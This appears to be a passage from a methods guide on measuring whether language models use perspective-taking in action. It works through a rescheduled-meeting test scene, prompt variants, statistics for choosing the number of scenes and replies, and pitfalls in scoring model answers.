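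Help can also supply an ability instead of revealing it. Many image-recognition networks label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant because they rely on texture. When researchers trained networks on images with misleading textures, the networks relied on shape instead. Firestone concludes that such networks could classify by shape but did not because their original training did not require it. However, the new training may have given them that ability.

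Prompts raise the same problem. Researchers can check whether a simple program without the ability could succeed with the same help. If a prompt lists the blocks that the director can see and tells the model to choose the largest one on the list, a few lines of code would pass. A suggestion to consider what each person knows would not help such a program, so success after it is better evidence of the model's ability. Researchers can also give the same kind of help with false content. On SimpleToM, one model improved considerably even when its reminder contained the wrong answer.

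### One scene, several prompts

Priya's group chat can work as a test scene if it covers more than one meeting. When she leaves the chat, the budget meeting is on Wednesday, the hiring meeting on Thursday and the training meeting on Friday. The others then swap the budget and hiring meetings. Priya, who hasn't heard about the swap, emails the assistant: "Please send me the agenda for Wednesday's meeting."

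Priya means the budget meeting. Sending the hiring agenda is an egocentric error, and sending the training agenda is a different kind of error. Without the training meeting, every error would look egocentric. A good assistant would also tell her about the swap, but the score depends only on which agenda it sends.

| Version | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "Which meeting does Priya think is on Wednesday?" | Ability |
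| Action | Only Priya's email | Use without prompting |
| Report, then action | Both, in one conversation | Whether asking changes the action |
| Meaning | "Which meeting does Priya mean?" | Whether the model interprets her words correctly but reads the request to act differently |
| Stated rule | The prompt adds that Priya doesn't know about the swap and means the meetings as she knew them | Whether errors remain when the request is unambiguous |
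| Fact control | "When did Priya leave?" and "Which meeting is on Wednesday now?" | Finding the facts |
| Instruction control | Priya asks for "the budget agenda" | Carrying out a request |
| Permitted use | Priya sees the swap before she leaves | Whether the model uses new information when it should |
| Twin scene | The hiring meeting is on Wednesday at first, then swaps with the budget meeting | A preference for one meeting |

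Each version runs in its own call, so an answer to one can't influence another. The action version shows what the model does when nobody has asked about Priya's knowledge, which matters because asking the visibility question changed many models' choices in the director task. The calls for all the versions should also run together in random order, because Guo and colleagues found in the October director study that gpt-6-sol's rate of choosing the hidden block on an identical prompt varied by up to 8.1 percentage points between sets of calls.

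The rule is necessary because someone could otherwise argue that Priya needs the hiring agenda, since the hiring meeting is the one she'll find on Wednesday. With the rule, sending that agenda is clearly a mistake. But the rule also reveals part of the inference, so researchers need results both with and without it.

Combining the permitted-use and twin versions gives four scenes, in which Priya either misses the swap or sees it, and either the budget or the hiring meeting is originally scheduled for Wednesday. A model gets exactly half of them right if it always sends the budget agenda, always follows the old calendar, or always follows the new one. To do better, a model has to take account of what Priya saw.

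The action a model has to take should require as little as possible beyond inferring the other's perspective. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same belief problems as questions and as actions in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. In the action version, models had to move characters and objects until someone held a particular belief. In the question version, they read a story with the same outcome and answered questions about it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of passing a false-belief problem were about an eighth as high in the action version. At that ratio, a model that passed 80% of the questions (odds of 4 to 1) would pass a third of the actions (odds of 1 to 2). GPT-5 did about equally well on both.

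Sonnet may have had trouble with planning, since the actions required several steps and the questions didn't. Sending one of three files requires hardly any planning. Slater and colleagues' item-by-item comparison of the two versions is still worth copying. If the actions were simply harder, a model would almost never pass an action and fail the matching questions. If that happened often, it would suggest that the questions require something the actions don't.

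To test adaptation in Riemer and colleagues' sense, researchers could continue the exchange for several rounds and see whether the assistant stops making the mistake. Priya would keep using the old calendar and correct the assistant when it sends the wrong file.

Using more than one answer format shows whether a result depends on the format. The model could name the meeting, choose from a list, or attach the file with a tool. People should take the same test, because they make some errors even on easy problems. *Humanity's First Exam* includes only problems that at least three of four people solved, but individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the problems they attempted.

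### Adding help in small steps

If the model sends the wrong agenda, researchers can repeat the action version with increasing amounts of help:

1. An irrelevant sentence.
2. "Consider what each person knows."
3. The report question, without an answer.
4. The fact that Priya doesn't know about the swap.
5. The conclusion that she means the meeting that was on Wednesday when she left.
6. Answered examples from other scenes.

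The irrelevant sentence shows how much the model's choices change with any change to the prompt. Success after the general advice is good evidence of an unused ability, because the advice contains nothing about Priya or the meetings. Success after the report question is also evidence of an unused ability, although the question draws attention to Priya.

If the model succeeds only when told what Priya knows, it can infer what she means from that, but it may not be able to work out what she knows. The report version can show whether it can. If the model succeeds only when given the conclusion, its success shows only that it can follow an instruction.

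Answered examples are the hardest to interpret. If Priya missed the swap in all of them, the model may learn to use the old calendar every time, as models may have learned an answer pattern on SimpleToM. The examples should therefore include scenes in which she saw the swap, and the test should use different kinds of scene, such as one in which someone has moved a parcel.

### Longer chats and less reasoning

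The next step is to run the same scenes in short and long chats, with either a little or a lot of reasoning, which gives four combinations. The short chats might have 2,000 tokens and the long ones 100,000. Some long chats should include unrelated talk, and others competing passages about more departures and rescheduled meetings. To separate the effect of total length from that of the distance between Priya's departure and her email, researchers can add the text either before she leaves or between the two events.

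For reasoning, evaluators should record how many tokens the model writes instead of relying on the effort setting. They should also check whether a model with its reasoning turned off still reasons in its reply. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) describes a check in which another model reads the replies and looks for steps towards the answer. Reply length can be a poor substitute for this check. On one set of questions whose answers are names, just 13% of the replies that contained reasoning were longer than 64 tokens. Across all the questions, a 16-token cutoff caught nearly all the replies that contained reasoning.

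If the scenes are pictures, reasoning may have little effect because the model has misperceived something. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model got all 16 replies in a family right. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased that rate by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic problems but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. Giving the model the same facts as text would show whether perception is the obstacle.

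### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers test one model on 200 scenes in which Priya misses the swap, and collect five replies to each version. They count a version as correct if at least four replies are right, which a model guessing among three meetings would manage only 4.5% of the time. They then calculate the explicit-to-applied gap and a second number, the use rate:

use rate = scenes both reported and acted on correctly ÷ scenes reported correctly

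The first row of this table gives invented results for a short chat. The other rows show four possible results for the same model in a long chat.

| Result | Reported correctly | Acted on correctly | Both | Gap | Use rate | Meaning correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 180 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 135 | 20 points | 75% | 75% | 98% |
| Long chat: missing ability | 112 (56%) | 94 (47%) | 84 | 9 points | 75% | 48% | 96% |
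| Long chat: unused ability | 176 (88%) | 80 (40%) | 75 | 48 points | 43% | 42% | 96% |
| Long chat: changed reading | 176 (88%) | 80 (40%) | 75 | 48 points | 43% | 80% | 96% |
| Long chat: general decline | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) | 78 | 15 points | 65% | 47% | 62% |

In the short chat, the gap is 90 − 70 = 20 points, and the use rate is 135 / 180 = 75%. In the missing-ability row, the gap falls by 11 points even though the model has got worse, because it makes fewer correct reports but acts on the same share of them. In the unused-ability row, the model's reports hardly change, but the gap grows by 28 points and the use rate falls by 32 percentage points.

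The changed-reading row has the same gap and use rate as the unused-ability row, and only the meaning question distinguishes them. In the changed-reading row, the model correctly identifies which meeting Priya means in 80% of scenes, but it interprets the request to send an agenda as referring to the current calendar. Stating the rule should then remove most of its errors.

In the general-decline row, the model also fails many of the controls. It may have lost track of the messages or the instruction, so researchers can't attribute its errors to perspective-taking until they fix that problem.

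The use rate can also be misleading, because the scenes a model can still report in a long chat are probably the easier ones. Suppose the model had acted correctly in the short chat in 101 of the 112 scenes in the missing-ability row. Its use rate on those scenes would have fallen from 90% to 75%, even though its overall rate stayed at 75%. Researchers should therefore also compare use rates on only the scenes that the model reports correctly in both chats.

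Real results will often mix these patterns. In a long chat, a model might lose some of its ability and also use what remains less often. On the same scenes, its reports would then be less accurate and its use rate would be lower.

### How many scenes and replies

With 180 reported scenes, a use rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65%, researchers need about 330 reported scenes in each chat, if they treat the two chats as separate samples. To test whether reasoning changes that fall by 10 points, they need roughly twice as many scenes in each combination of chat and reasoning setting.

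Running 330 scenes in nine versions and four combinations, with five replies each, takes 59,400 calls per model. A two-stage plan takes fewer calls. The first stage runs all nine versions in the short chat. The second runs only the report, action, meaning and fact-control versions in the four combinations, which takes 26,400 calls.

Collecting more replies to the same scene doesn't replace adding scenes. If each scene gets *m* replies, the amount of independent information is roughly:

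effective number of replies = total replies / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between replies to the same scene. It is 0 if those replies are no more alike than replies to different scenes, and 1 if the model always does the same thing in a given scene. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example of how large ρ can be. A small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed every attempt at 83 of them and solved 10 every time. Variation between attempts at the same task was only 34% of the total variation, so ρ was about 0.66. At that value, 1,000 replies from 200 scenes carry about as much information as 275 independent replies.

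The right margin of error depends on whether a claim is about the same tasks or new ones. When the coding agent repeated the same tasks, its total score over 512 attempts had a standard deviation of 1.0 points. A formula that treats all attempts as independent gives 1.75 points, which is too high for repeats of the same tasks but too low for new tasks, where the formula for effective replies gives about 3 points. Claims about perspective-taking concern new scenes, so researchers should calculate margins of error by resampling whole scenes, with all their versions and replies.

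### Getting it right every time

An average can hide unreliable use. Kelly and colleagues collected *n* = 6 replies to each problem and calculated two probabilities from the number correct, *c*:

at least one of k correct = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all k correct = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If five of six replies are right and four are drawn at random, at least one of the four must be right, but the chance that all four are right is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. For a family of four problems, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that all the drawn replies are right for each problem, then multiply the four chances.

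Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of individual replies right and GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8%, a difference of 6.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 16 replies right in 63.0% of families and GPT-6.2 Astra in 92.4%, a difference of 29.4 points. The problems were ones that earlier models had sometimes failed, so these figures don't describe performance on everyday questions. But small error rates also add up for an assistant that must not reveal what a colleague isn't supposed to know. If it handles each request correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will handle 16 requests without a mistake only 44% of the time.

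Comparing results across a family of similar problems also helps to find the cause of a failure. A model that lacks an ability should fail most of the problems in a family that requires it. In Kelly and colleagues' results, failing one problem only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Different models also tended to fail the same problem. In 83 of the 122 families in which at least two models made errors, a single problem accounted for at least half of the failed replies. If most models send Priya the wrong agenda in one scene and the right one in its close variants, researchers should check that scene's wording first.

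### Cut-off, unreadable and misread answers

Some errors come from the way researchers collect and score replies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on school maths problems, where it normally scores about 92%. Its reasoning was on by mistake, and many replies reached the token limit before giving an answer. The low score at first looked like an effect of the answer format.

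When a family counts as correct only if every reply in it is right, a few missing answers can lower the score noticeably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached the output limit in only 2.0% of its replies, but this affected 14.7% of the families. Kelly and colleagues therefore report wrong answers, refusals, cut-off replies and technical errors separately, and show how the scores would change if the last three counted as correct. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share of families with every reply right would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%.

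Studies also differ in how they treat unreadable replies. *ScopeBench* (2026) keeps them in the total but doesn't count them as errors, whereas *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) leaves them out. Suppose 100 replies about Priya's email include 40 that name the right agenda, 40 that name the hiring agenda and 20 that are unreadable. The rate of egocentric errors is 40% by the first method and 50% by the second. If one version of the prompt produces more unreadable replies than another, the choice of method can create or hide a difference in error rate between the two versions.

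Strict scoring can make a model seem to lack an ability it has. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy with and without the relevant rule in the prompt, and classes a question answered wrongly both times as a reasoning failure. The researchers first counted 168 such failures, but then found that they had marked some correct answers wrong because of how they were worded. When they gave models a list of options for the affected questions, the number fell to 77. The list may also have made those questions easier, so scoring errors may not explain the whole drop.

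Scoring the probabilities of fixed options has a different weakness. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found it in a task that itself involves other people's knowledge. The prompt contained a short note about a text and a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model then had to forecast how many of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The researchers compared the probabilities of these five numbers as the first token of the reply.

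In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was a letter answering the multiple-choice question rather than a number. In one example, the five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The model was following two instructions in order there, writing "A" and then, on the next line, its forecast of 50. Anyone who looked only at the first token might conclude that it had ignored the readers and answered for itself.

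The simplest check is to add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens:

option mass = Σ P(first token of option | prompt)

If two options start with the same token, that token's probability counts only once toward the option mass, and the score doesn't distinguish those options. When the option mass is below 0.5, the model will probably write something other than one of the options, so researchers should let it continue and read the output. Results from any test scored by option probabilities, including those of Saxena and colleagues on SimpleToM, would be easier to interpret if the option mass were reported with them.

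Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" moved most of the probability to the five numbers. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the chance that a forecast was higher for a question the reader got right than for one the reader got wrong rose from 49% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%. The forecasts still had a higher average squared error than always saying 50. The scoring had hidden only a little ability to judge what a reader would know.
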